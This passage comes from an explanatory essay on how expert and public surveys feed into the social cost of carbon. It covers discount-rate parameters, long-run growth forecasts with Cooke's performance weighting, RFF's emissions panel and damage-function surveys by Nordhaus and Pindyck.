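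The median of the rates implied by each respondent's own answers for the components of the Ramsey rule is 3%, while the median recommended rate is 2%. Taking the median of each component separately hides this discrepancy, because the three medians give 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1%, which could easily be mistaken for confirmation of the rule.

### Why the parts must stay together

A Monte Carlo simulation that draws ρ from all the answers about ρ, and η from all the answers about η, creates experts who do not exist. Suppose growth is 2% and there are two experts. Expert A chooses a ρ of 0% and an η of 2, and expert B a ρ of 2% and an η of 1. Both arrive at a discount rate of 4%. Independent draws give four equally likely combinations:

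| | η = 2 (from A) | η = 1 (from B) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0% (from A) | 4% | 2% |
| ρ = 2% (from B) | 6% | 4% |

Half of the draws now have a rate of 2% or 6%, which neither expert supports. The average discount factor at year 100 rises from 0.018 to 0.044, so the simulation values distant damage at 2.4 times what both experts would. The general formula for a fixed growth rate shows where the extra spread comes from:

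variance of r = variance of ρ + g² × variance of η + 2g × covariance of ρ and η

For A and B the three terms are 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero. Independent draws leave out the last term.

In the real survey, independent draws would err in the opposite direction. If the three parts were unrelated, their means and standard deviations would imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for the discount rate, but the respondents' actual combinations have a standard deviation of 3.5. Economists who chose a high ρ also tended to forecast high growth, with a correlation of 0.36 in the first version of Drupp and colleagues' paper. A few extreme combinations, including one that implies a rate of 26%, widen the spread further. Independent draws would therefore produce too few very low rates, which matter most for distant damage. Since the error can go either way, the safe procedure is to pick a respondent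 at random and use all of that person's answers.

It is less clear that growth should be kept together with ρ and η. Future growth is an empirical question, and modellers may forecast it better than discounting specialists do. But A and B have the same discount rate only when growth is 2%. If the modeller uses 1% instead, A's discount rate falls to 2% and B's to 3%. Economists who chose ρ and η to produce a discount rate they already had in mind might well choose different values if they accepted the new forecast.

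### A wider group of economists on risk

Drupp and colleagues asked for a risk-free rate. Their respondents were to assume that someone had already converted each uncertain benefit into its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that people would value just as highly. Governments usually skip this step and discount the expected benefit, and the risk then has to enter through the discount rate. The standard formula in finance is

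r = risk-free rate + β × risk premium

Here β is the percentage change in a project's benefits when national income changes by 1%. A new railway line carries the most traffic in a boom, when an extra dollar matters least, so it has a positive β and should have a higher discount rate. Intensive-care beds are most useful in a pandemic, when incomes are low, so they may have a negative β.

In early 2021 Gollier and colleagues asked 5,392 economists from the top tenth of a ranking by publications whether governments should make this adjustment. Of the 948 who answered, 76% said yes. The survey covered the profession at large, and respondents rated their familiarity with social discounting at 3.9 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who favoured adjustment and completed the survey then gave rates for particular projects over ten years.

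| | Mean recommended rate |
|---|---|
| Railways | 3.38% |
| Hospitals | 2.79% |
| Climate mitigation | 2.28% |
| Risk-free benefits | 2.30% |

The order is roughly what the theory predicts, but the differences are small. Gollier and colleagues used US data on output by sector to estimate a β of 2.27 for rail transport and −0.32 for hospitals. France, which they describe as the only country that adjusts its rates in this way, uses a risk premium of 2%. With that premium, the discount rates for railways and hospitals should differ by about five percentage points, but the economists' rates differed by 0.6. The economists also set the rate for hospitals above the risk-free rate, although a negative β implies a rate below it. Sector output is an imperfect guide to the benefits of a public project, but that can hardly explain a discrepancy this large. The respondents seem to accept the principle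 of adjusting rates for risk without having worked out what it implies.

For climate policy, even the sign of β is debatable. It is positive if the main uncertainty is economic growth, because a richer world emits more and has more to lose, so cutting emissions brings the largest benefits when people are rich. It is negative if the main uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to CO2, because cutting emissions then helps most in the worlds that warming has made poorer. Gollier and two co-authors had earlier used DICE to estimate a β between zero and one. With a β of 0.5 and the French premium, a risk-free rate of 2% becomes 3%, and the present value of a dollar of expected damage in a century falls from 14 cents to 5. The average respondent's climate rate was almost the same as the risk-free rate, which implies a β of about zero. Models that apply the Ramsey rule inside each Monte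 Carlo draw already make this risk adjustment.

The mean climate rate of 2.28% is well below Weitzman's 3.96%. Interest rates and growth expectations also fell between the two surveys, so the lower figure does not show that economists had come to care more about the distant future.

### Philosophers

Economists have no particular training in the ethics of ρ and η, so Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers the questions from the economists' survey. They found only 46 philosophers with relevant publications. Of these, 29 replied, a much higher response rate than the economists', but only 11 recommended a discount rate and 10 gave both ρ and η.

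The 11 rates had a mean of 2.27%, the same as the economists', and ten of the 11 philosophers would accept 2%. Nesje and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that both professions' rates came from the same distribution, but with 11 answers the test could detect only large differences. Many of the philosophers surveyed doubted that a discount rate can capture what we owe to later generations, and the agreement on 2% holds only among those willing to name a rate.

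The two professions arrive at similar discount rates using different parameter values. Among philosophers, 64% chose a ρ of exactly zero, compared with 25% of economists, which lowers the philosophers' rates. The philosophers' median η was higher, at 1.25 compared with 1, which raises their rates as long as incomes grow. Only the difference in ρ is statistically significant.

An earlier version of the paper, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, includes the philosophers' comments in full. Economists who disliked the Ramsey rule mostly wanted to extend it, for instance to cover uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature. Philosophers more often wrote about rights and duties. One philosopher would set ρ at zero for wrongful harm to future people, including climate damage, and at 3% for everything else. Another defended a positive ρ by arguing that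 we are permitted to favour people closer to us, and would let it decline over a few generations. A model with a single ρ can't represent either position. Although the philosophers put more weight on ethics, half of them recommended a rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate, compared with 27% of economists.

Nesje and colleagues also ran the answers through an updated version of DICE, and the SCC was much higher when they took the median of each parameter separately than when they took the median of the individual runs. Among the ten philosophers with complete answers, the median ρ was 0.075% and the median η was 1.25, a pair that none of them had chosen. That pair gave an SCC of $219 per tonne of CO2 for 2020. When they ran the model once for each philosopher and took the median run, the SCC was $112. Three philosophers had chosen the values behind that run, a ρ of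 zero and an η of 2. For the economists, the two methods gave $227 and $130.

The professions agree under either method, and the SCC depends more on the method than on the profession. The median run arguably represents the group better, because it follows from a position that someone holds. The paper's headline figure of about $220 comes from the separate medians.

### The public

Dong and colleagues estimated ρ and η for ordinary people. They used an existing survey of 76 countries that had asked people how willing they were to give something up today to gain more later, and had offered them hypothetical choices between payments now and in a year. Similar questions covered attitudes to risk. They converted the answers into a ρ and an η for each of 79,272 people, calculated an SCC for each person, and averaged the results, weighting the sample to represent the world's population.

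The average SCC was $30.5 per tonne of carbon, or about $8 per tonne of CO2. The researchers then ran the model once with the average ρ and η, and the SCC was $5.4 per tonne of carbon. They call the difference the Weitzman premium. Like Weitzman's declining schedule, it arises because the most patient people dominate the average. Across different damage functions, growth scenarios and calibrations, averaging over individuals raised the SCC by a factor of 2.7 to 195.

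The correlation between ρ and η also affects the SCC in this sample. Patient people tended to have a low η, which produces more very low and very high discount rates. When Dong and colleagues treated ρ and η as independent and fitted a gamma curve to each, the average SCC was $13.2 per tonne of carbon instead of $30.5. Some of that gap comes from the poor fit of the curves, which cannot include people with a ρ or an η of exactly zero.

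Both these low figures and the large premium need cautious interpretation. The figures are low partly because the model assumes that vulnerability falls with income and partly because the public appears impatient. The average ρ is 3.4% and the average η is 2.2, so with growth of 1.7% the discount rate is 7.1%, about three times what economists recommend. But the original survey measured patience on an index with no natural link to ρ. Dong and colleagues rescaled the index so that its 5th and 95th percentiles matched those of Drupp's economists, and did the same for η. The public's answers therefore determine who is more patient than whom on a scale set by the economists' answers. This linear conversion also loses the economists' cluster of answers near zero, which could make the public look more impatient than it is. However, the calibrated answers from Western Europe and North America gave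 a distribution of SCCs close to the one from the economists, which supports the conversion.

Dong and colleagues describe the equally weighted average as direct democracy, with one person, one vote. But if people voted on a carbon price equal to the SCC, the median person's SCC of about $7 per tonne of carbon would win, not the average of $30.5. The average is higher than the SCC of 77% of the population because it gives a patient minority influence far out of proportion to its size.

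### Whose values should count

The argument for asking experts is that the parameters are hard to understand. Someone choosing η has to know that a higher value makes distant damage count for less if incomes grow and for more if they shrink. Most people, unlike specialists, have never had reason to think about this. Drupp and colleagues add that governments already consult specialists on discounting, so it is better to know what many of them think than to rely on a few prominent names.

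However, knowing what a parameter does gives nobody special authority over its value. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta has called for a more democratic approach, and several of Drupp's respondents questioned whether economists should have this role. The specialists are also an unusual group. Only 16 of the 183 whose sex the researchers could identify were women, and none worked in Africa. Philosophers have the relevant training, but the ten who gave a complete answer disagreed with one another about both parameters. In *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, the University of Copenhagen's summary of the philosophers' survey, Nesje argues that economists should not be the only people giving such advice.

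The public has the stronger claim to decide, because it bears the costs of climate policy and of warming. But so far researchers have measured only private patience about money over a year. A poor household may prefer cash now because it needs to eat, which does not mean it thinks its grandchildren matter less. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024), an earlier paper by Tol and colleagues, used representative data on attitudes to time and risk and found a substantially lower SCC in the global south than in the north. If poverty explains part of that difference, using the south's apparent preferences in a model makes present hardship a reason to do less about future harm.

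It would be sensible to have specialists forecast growth and interest rates, and to ask members of the public about ρ and η after showing them what different values imply. Some of the economists and philosophers proposed something similar in their comments, but none of these surveys tried it. For now, the economists' pairs of ρ and η are the better input to a model, because the available figures for the public are already scaled using those pairs.

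## Economic growth to 2100 and 2300

Growth should be the term of the Ramsey rule that specialists can forecast best, if they can forecast any. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, surveyed economists about income per person up to 2100. In 2019 Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, began asking another panel about incomes up to 2300, and EPA later took its income projections from that work. Both panels gave wide ranges, and the width of the final distributions depended partly on how the analysts combined the answers and which ones they left out.

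### Thirteen economists on growth to 2100

Christensen and colleagues started with some of the best-known growth economists and asked them to suggest others. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, a companion paper, they approached 25 people from the summer of 2014 and received 13 complete sets of answers for 2010–2100. Each economist gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average annual growth in real income per person. The questions covered the world, the United States, China, and high-, middle- and low-income countries.

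The resulting distribution of world growth rates has a median of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth of 2.1% would make the average person in 2100 about 6.5 times as rich as the average person was in 2010. The multiple would be about 2.4 if growth were one standard deviation lower, at 1.0%, and 17 if it were one standard deviation higher, at 3.2%.

*Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2015) presented interim results from 11 economists, with a normal curve fitted to each person's percentiles for growth. The centres of the curves ranged from 0.6% to 4.3% a year. With EPA's values of ρ and η, those two rates imply discount rates of 0.9% and 5.5%. The economists' confidence varied even more. One economist's curve had a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points, which implies an 80% chance that growth over 90 years would average between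 2.1% and 2.6%, while another's had a standard deviation of 2.16 points.

Christensen averaged the 11 economists' 10th percentiles, then their 25th percentiles and so on, and fitted a normal curve to the averages. The companion paper confirms that the team did the same with the final 13. This is quantile averaging, which drops most of the disagreement between experts. The effect is easy to calculate from the 11 interim curves:

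| | Averaged percentiles | Linear pool of the same curves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.15 points | 1.57 points |
| Probability that average growth is negative | 2% | 7% |
| Probability that average growth exceeds 4% | 7% | 12% |

Christensen also tried a second method, averaging the centres and the standard deviations of the fitted curves, and got almost the same answer. This is expected, because the two methods are algebraically identical for normal curves. The companion paper also reports that its results changed little between two methods of combination. If these are the same two methods, that check could not have revealed the difference in the table.

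For comparison, Christensen and colleagues made a statistical forecast using Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson's method, which extrapolates from slow movements in past growth. The companion paper reports that the forecast's uncertainty aligned closely with the survey's and calls this useful corroboration. However, the two sources overlap, since the economists received historical growth rates for 1900–2000 along with the questions. The match also depends on the rule for combining the economists' answers, because a linear pool would probably have been noticeably wider than the statistical forecast.

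### A range wider than the modellers had planned for

Six modelling teams used the survey's distribution in their integrated assessment models. Running a large model a million times is impractical, so each team ran its model for 125 combinations of income growth, population growth and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2). The researchers then fitted a smooth surface to the results and drew a million combinations from it.

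The researchers fixed the 125 combinations before they had the survey results. The highest growth rate was one percentage point above each model's baseline, which reached only the 83rd percentile of the economists' distribution, so they had to extrapolate beyond it. In tests with DICE, the extrapolation was reliable up to about two standard deviations above the baseline. Beyond that it overstated warming, because fossil fuel runs out in DICE when the economy grows that fast. In FUND, another of the six models, the approximation matched the standard deviation of most outcomes to within about 1%, but its figure for climate damage was off by 44%.

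The researchers drew population growth and income growth independently, although the two may well be related. In DICE, this simplification made little difference to the uncertainty about warming in 2100. A perfect correlation between the two would have changed the standard deviation of warming by 9%, and a more plausible correlation of 0.25 would have changed it by about 2%.

Christensen and colleagues fed the survey's growth range into DICE, where faster growth without new climate policy means higher emissions. ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*, a reprint of Yale's announcement, reports that this gave a probability of about 35% that carbon concentrations will exceed those in the most severe standard scenario. A later panel on emissions, described below, thought such an outcome far less likely.

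### Whether anyone is an expert on 2100

In a commentary on the paper, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, a leading practitioner of expert elicitation, doubted whether anyone is an expert on growth in 2100. Knowing why some countries grew rich in the 20th century doesn't obviously help predict growth in the late 21st. The companion paper justifies the survey partly by noting that combining forecasts reduces errors, but the evidence it cites is about short-run forecasts.

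*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested several statistical methods on past data at horizons of up to 50 years. For growth in income per person, ranges meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time did so about that often in the median country, but the rate varied widely between countries. There is no comparable record for economists' judgements, or for any method at 90 years.

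The case for surveying economists anyway is that the past may be a poor guide to future growth. Christensen and colleagues wanted people who could weigh trends too new to appear in historical data. A modeller who doesn't use a survey still has to choose a growth rate, and experts also wrote the standard scenarios, but without assigning probabilities. Morgan's doubt is therefore a better reason to widen the survey's range, which quantile averaging narrowed, than to discard the survey.

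The forecast also predates the recent advances in AI, and professional opinion has changed since then. In *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, Kishor reports that US forecasters' median estimate of productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. This estimate covers one country and one decade, but an extra half a percentage point of annual growth sustained for 75 years would raise final income by about 45%. In newer surveys, respondents forecast growth under explicit assumptions about AI.

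### Ten economists on incomes to 2300

RFF's panel was smaller but its interviews were more thorough. The ten economists, recommended by their peers, included Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Melissa Dell, Robert Gordon, Chad Jones and Lant Pritchett. Brynjolfsson and Gordon are known for opposite views on whether digital technology will revive growth. Each economist gave five percentiles for income per head in the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Those who preferred to think in growth rates could use a spreadsheet that converted them into income levels. Interviewers also asked the economists to explain each high or low figure.

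Most of the economists expected slower growth than in the past century. For average growth from 2020 to 2300, the combined distribution runs from −0.6% a year at the 1st percentile to 4.4% at the 99th. The corresponding range from Christensen and colleagues' normal curve, for the whole world and only to 2100, is −0.5% to 4.7%. The range to 2300 is nearly as wide, even though good and bad decades might offset one another over the longer period, because the RFF panel took seriously the possibility that growth stays high or low for centuries.

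When asked what might cause low growth, the economists most often named climate change, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises. The model for the social cost of carbon (SCC) subtracts climate damage from income separately, so using a growth forecast that already includes the damage counts some of it twice. RFF asked the economists to revise their answers as if temperatures had never responded to CO2. Only two did, and their changes were minor. Several others said they couldn't separate climate change from everything else in their forecasts. Some double counting therefore probably remains, which overstates the probability of slow growth.

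### How Cooke's method scores experts

RFF weighted the economists using the classical model, a performance-weighting method that Roger Cooke, a co-author of the RFF study, developed in the 1980s. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, because the analyst tests whether each expert's stated probabilities fit the true answers to the test questions.

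One economist opted out of the test. The other nine gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for 11 quantities, without looking anything up. Six of the quantities were average growth and its year-to-year variability from 1980 to 2017 in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Another was the average size of the errors in the US Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts. The other four were the cost of starting a business and the time it takes to enforce a contract, each in low-income and high-income countries.

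The three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bands. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, 5% of true values should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst compares these shares, p, with the shares that occurred, s, over N questions:

test statistic = 2N × sum over the four bands of s ln(s/p)

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an accurate expert would, by chance, get a test statistic at least as large as the one observed. Suppose none of the 11 true values falls in an expert's lowest band, five fall in each of the two middle bands and one falls in the highest. The statistic is 1.40 and the score is 0.71, the same as the best score in the panel. If three fall in the lowest band, three in the highest and five between them, the score drops to 0.003.

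An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the method also measures information, meaning how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. Halving the information score corresponds roughly to doubling the width of the 90% ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. RFF used a cut-off of 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Rennert and colleagues give the scores in an appendix, without linking them to names:

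| | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Expert 6 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.23 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Expert 5 | 0.22 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Expert 4 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Expert 7 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Expert 8 | 0.018 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 0.008 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | 0.0003 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Performance-weighted panel | 0.49 | 0.46 | |
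| Equally weighted panel | 0.37 | 0.27 | |

Another version of the method picks whichever cut-off gives the combined distribution the best score. Here it would have given all the weight to one of the ten economists, Expert 1. RFF rejected this version because the result would have changed greatly if Expert 1 had not taken part. With the cut-off at 0.05, dropping any one economist made little difference to the result.

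### Whether performance weights help

The main evidence for performance weighting comes from cross-validation. The analyst sets the weights using some of the test questions, checks the combined distribution against the rest and repeats this with different splits. When Colson and Cooke did this for the 33 studies mentioned earlier, performance weights beat equal weights in 26. Performance weighting also seems to improve point forecasts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi used data on 530 experts and found that the medians of performance-weighted distributions were more accurate than those of equally weighted ones.

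The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008, from a smaller set of studies, that the advantage largely disappeared when he tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. The 26 wins out of 33 weaken that objection considerably, but they show only that experts who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others of the same kind. Ten of RFF's 11 questions were about facts from the recent past, and the other was about errors in five-year forecasts. Knowing how long it takes to enforce a contract in a poor country, for example, may not help an expert forecast incomes in 2200.

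Eleven questions are too few to rank the economists precisely. An expert whose 90% ranges miss four of the 11 true values, two on each side, still scores 0.13 and passes, although an accurate expert would miss about one. The differences among those who pass are mostly noise. Experts 1 and 4 had nearly the same information score, yet Expert 1 received almost four times the weight. Just three true values falling in different bands could produce the gap between their accuracy scores of 0.71 and 0.20. According to the appendix, a difference between scores of 0.4 and 0.5 is unimportant, but such differences still affect the weights.

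RFF tested whether the differences in the economists' scores were due to chance by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among them 1,000 times. If some economists were less accurate than others, the reshuffled panels should rarely contain an accuracy score as low as the worst real one, which was Expert 9's. The lowest score was higher than Expert 9's in 91% of the reshuffled panels, below the appendix's 95% threshold for significance. The results for the other measures of accuracy were even closer to chance. The information scores did differ significantly, so some economists consistently gave narrower ranges than others.

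Performance weighting mainly narrowed the range of forecasts and otherwise made little difference. The equally weighted panel also passed the accuracy test, and its median forecast was somewhat higher than the performance-weighted one for 2050 but almost the same by 2300. RFF used the narrower, performance-weighted range, but the wider one seems the safer input because the weights were based on 11 questions and there is no way to check a forecast for 2200.

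### Applying the panel's view to 2,000 growth paths

RFF took incomes for individual countries from the model by Müller, Stock and Watson. In this model, each country's income depends on a global frontier, represented by the OECD, and on the country's own deviation from it. The model also groups countries so that incomes within a group tend to rise or fall together relative to the frontier. It produced 2,000 equally likely futures, each with one path for the frontier and 113 national deviations.

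Following advice from the US National Academies, RFF gave the panel of economists more weight relative to the statistical model at longer horizons. The panel's weight rises linearly from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, reaching about 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100. EPA's discounted damages peak before 2100, so the statistical model had more influence than the economists in the individual years that contribute most to the SCC.

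Rennert and colleagues applied these weights to percentiles, which is again quantile averaging. For example, the target 95th percentile for 2100 is 41% of the way from the model's 95th percentile to the panel's. RFF had kept the disagreement among the economists by averaging their probabilities, but using quantile averaging to combine the panel with the model dropped most of the disagreement between those two.

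The next step was to use iterative proportional fitting to give the 2,000 futures new probabilities that matched the targets. If 15% of the futures have an OECD income in 2200 above the target 95th percentile, when only 5% should, the algorithm cuts the probability of each to a third and raises the others to compensate. It does the same for every band between percentiles and then for the other target years. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous ones, so the algorithm cycles through the years until all of them fit, while keeping the probabilities as equal as possible.

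The panel's views affect the projections for poor countries only indirectly. If those views make a future with a rich OECD less likely, the outcomes for India and Nigeria in that future become less likely too. The economists gave no opinion about whether poor countries will catch up with rich ones, so that part of the projection comes entirely from the statistical model.

For population, RFF extended the United Nations' statistical method to 2300 and asked nine demographers to criticise the results. They thought the range was too narrow and suggested reducing the model's lower bound for world fertility in 2300 from 1.66 children per woman to 1.2. RFF widened the model accordingly and arrived at a median world population of 7.5 billion in 2300, with a 95% range from 2.3 to 25.8 billion. It then matched population paths to income paths at random, which leaves out any link between fertility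 and income, so a world of 2 billion people is as likely to be rich as a world of 25 billion.

### The futures that RFF left out

One of the ten economists included events that would end global civilisation. RFF excluded these answers, explaining in a footnote that such events were outside the survey's scope, did not fit the assumptions of US policy analysis and "unreasonably distorted the combined distributions toward extreme values". RFF did not say how likely the economist thought these events were.

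The exclusion could bias the SCC in either direction. The risk of extinction should lower the SCC, because later warming would harm nobody. A constant 0.1% yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as adding 0.1 points to ρ, and the UK's discount rate includes an allowance of this kind. The risk of a collapse with survivors should raise the SCC. With EPA's η of 1.24, a dollar counts 17 times as much to someone who has lost 90% of their income. Such a person has fewer dollars to lose, but if damage stays proportional to income, the harm from warming still counts about 1.7 times as much as it would have without the collapse.

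A government agency can reasonably plan on the assumption that civilisation continues, but this makes the growth distribution conditional on that assumption. Its 1st percentile therefore no longer reflects the panel's full view of how badly things could go. The excluded economist may have been the only one to take the question literally, since RFF had asked everyone for a level of OECD income per head with a 1 in 100 chance that the true figure would be lower.

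RFF also limited the statistical model's extreme paths. For every horizon up to 150 years, it found the fastest and slowest growth that any country had sustained. Over 50 years, the extremes were 7.0% a year in Equatorial Guinea and −2.4% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Few countries have longer records, so RFF added a second pair of limits, −0.88% and +5.1% a year, from the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the panel's distribution. It applied whichever limit was looser at each horizon. Where a country's income went past the limit, RFF reset it to the limit and kept the rest of the path. This affected less than 1% of values at each end.

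The long-run limits come from a panel that was asked about the OECD as a whole, but RFF applied them to individual countries, whose growth varies more. The limits are still loose, since even 5% annual growth is implausible according to the appendix. The new probabilities shrank the upper tail more than the limits did. Neither change affects the social cost of carbon much as long as the discount rate rises with growth within each draw.

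### Emissions at different levels of income

In July and August 2021, RFF asked another ten experts about greenhouse gas emissions up to 2300. RFF told them to include the climate policies they expected, so their answers are forecasts of emissions under those policies rather than in a world without policy. The experts included Keywan Riahi and Detlef van Vuuren. Riahi was the lead author of a paper on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the five standard scenarios with which RFF later compared the results.

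Each expert gave separate distributions for CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry at five levels of world income, which let them say how emissions depend on growth. The levels ranged from the lowest to the highest that the statistical model had produced. Several experts thought that fast growth would raise emissions until around 2050 and then bring rapid decarbonisation, because rich societies can afford clean technology and tend to want stricter policy. Others pointed out that rich societies could also adapt to warming and stop worrying about it. Slow growth would mean less energy use but also weaker policy and slower technical progress.

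The experts gave similar accounts but very different numbers. Assuming median growth, their median estimates for 2050 ranged from 15 to 45 billion tonnes of CO2, or from less than half of 2021 emissions to over 30% more. RFF again weighted the experts by performance, this time without a cut-off. Five of the ten scored below 0.05 on accuracy, and four received 90% of the weight. The equally weighted panel was slightly more accurate on the test questions than the performance-weighted one, but its ranges were wider.

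The survey also asked experts to estimate how much CO2 forests, farmland and removal technologies would emit or absorb. RFF sampled these estimates independently of fossil emissions. Some experts objected that societies will probably remove more CO2 to reach a particular climate target if they have emitted more. RFF acknowledged that linking the two would have narrowed the range of net emissions. Some experts also wanted to make emissions depend on population, which the survey did not allow.

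In the combined projections, median net CO2 emissions fall by about half by 2100, then approach zero but do not reach it. Median warming is almost 3°C in 2100, with about a 5% chance of staying below 2°C. CO2 emissions in SSP5, the highest of the SSPs, stay above the 99th percentile of RFF's distribution until the middle of the 22nd century. Three years earlier, Christensen and colleagues had estimated a probability of about 35% that concentrations would exceed those in the most severe scenario of the time.

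Most of this gap probably comes from the link between growth and emissions, since the two panels' ranges for growth were similar. In DICE without new policy, uncertainty about growth leads directly to uncertainty about emissions. RFF's experts expected policy and technology to weaken that link, and some thought growth itself could end it. Their view seems more realistic as a forecast, though part of the confidence in it comes from a panel that included people who had written the scenarios used for comparison.

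### From the panels to the social cost of carbon

In 2022 Rennert and a larger team combined the projections with new sector-by-sector estimates of damage. Their mean SCC, published in *Nature*, was $185 per tonne of CO2 (about $680 per tonne of carbon), with a 90% range of $44 to $413. The US government was using $51 at the time. Much of the increase came from the discount rate. With a near-term rate of 3% instead of 2%, the mean was $80.

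The growth panel still mattered, mainly because it included slow-growth futures, which the standard scenarios leave out and in which discount rates are low. The economists mentioned climate change most often as a cause of slow growth, so the double counting occurs where it can most affect the social cost of carbon (SCC).

EPA used RFF's projections of income, population and emissions for its 2023 estimates, which it applied that December in its rule on methane from oil and gas production. In January 2025 President Donald Trump disbanded the interagency group on the social cost of carbon (SCC) and told EPA to consider removing the SCC from federal decisions. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a statute plainly requires it, which ended routine federal use of the 2023 estimates.

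## The economic damage from warming: expert surveys and meta-analyses compared

The damage function determines what share of projected income the world loses to warming. Economists usually compare damage functions by the loss of world output at 3°C of warming, because most published estimates lie near that temperature. In surveys, experts' central estimates of this loss have ranged from about 2% to 9%. Estimates from meta-analyses have ranged from 2% to 18%, partly because the studies differ in which harms they include.

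### Nordhaus's interviews

Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, reports in-depth interviews with 19 natural and social scientists. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reprint the answers of the 18 who completed the questions on economic loss. Each gave a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for the loss under several scenarios. The table shows the average answer in each group, as a percentage of world output.

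| | Median, 3°C by 2090 | 90th percentile, 3°C by 2090 | Median, 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 22.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mainly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| All 18 | 3.6% | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists expected almost nine times the loss that the mainstream economists did, but their average appears to come from just two people, who answered 5% and 21%. Part of the gap may also come from different views of what counts as a loss. Respondents who expected heavy damage tended to place more of it outside the national accounts, in things without a market price, such as ecosystems.

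The overall mean of 3.6% also depends on a few respondents. The two largest answers, 16.3% and 21%, account for more than half of it, and the median answer was only 1.9%. When Nordhaus used the survey in his own modelling, he dropped the three highest and three lowest answers, which removed every natural scientist and lowered the mean to 1.8%.

Roughgarden and Schneider kept all 18 experts' estimates. They fitted a curve to each expert's percentiles, combined the curves in a linear pool and ran DICE 1,000 times with draws from the pool. At 3°C, the pool's most likely loss was close to zero, but its mean loss was 4.0%, and the probability of a loss above 10% was more than one in ten. The mean optimal carbon tax for 1995 was $40 per tonne of carbon ($11 per tonne of CO2), compared with $5 per tonne of carbon in the original DICE. They attributed about a third of the increase to the experts'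 higher average damage and the rest to the model's non-linearity, which makes a few disastrous draws raise the average tax by more than mild draws lower it.

### Pindyck's survey of large losses

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks that damage functions have little basis in theory or data and that the possibility of catastrophe largely determines the SCC. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, therefore asked experts about losses directly, without specifying a temperature. They gave the probability that, without further climate policy, warming would cut world GDP in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also said how fast emissions could grow, or would have to shrink, to rule out a loss of 20% or more. From these answers he calculated

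average SCC = present value of the GDP saved / present value of the emissions cut

Pindyck gives the example of a hypothetical expert who sees a 9% chance of losing 20% or more of GDP. Ruling out those outcomes lowers the expected loss in 50 years from 5% to 2.3%. At a discount rate of 4%, the GDP saved is worth $89 trillion. If this requires emissions to shrink by 2% a year instead of growing by 2%, the cut is 1.1 trillion tonnes, and dividing the GDP saved by the tonnes cut gives $81 per tonne of CO2. The result is $121 at a discount rate of 2.5% and $65 at 6%. It is less sensitive to the discount rate than an ordinary social cost of carbon (SCC) because Pindyck discounts the tonnes as well as the dollars. It also measures the average benefit per tonne of a very large cut, whereas an ordinary SCC measures the damage from one more tonne.

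In 2016, Pindyck emailed 6,833 researchers with highly cited work on climate change. About 1,000 (14.6%) replied, but about 9% of those he contacted gave usable answers. He calculated a social cost of carbon for each respondent, averaging $174 per tonne of CO2 for economists and $316 for climate scientists.

This gap between the disciplines is not very robust. Pindyck also fitted one curve to all the probabilities from each group, and the type of curve affected how the groups compared. With a thin-tailed gamma curve, the economists' SCC was lower, at $149 against $200. With a lognormal curve, the two were almost equal, and with a fat-tailed Fréchet curve, the economists' was higher, at $348 against $270. All three curves fitted the answers about equally well.

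Across both disciplines, the fitted curves imply a chance of about 26% that warming will cost at least a fifth of world output by 2066. Pindyck acknowledges that people with strong views may have been more likely to reply and may have exaggerated. Offering thresholds as high as 50% could also have led some respondents to give extreme losses more weight. The social cost of carbon (SCC) for the whole group was $209 to $295, depending on the curve. It fell to $67 to $86 when Pindyck kept only respondents who were fairly confident in their probabilities and removed more outliers.

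### Howard and Sylvan's surveys of economists

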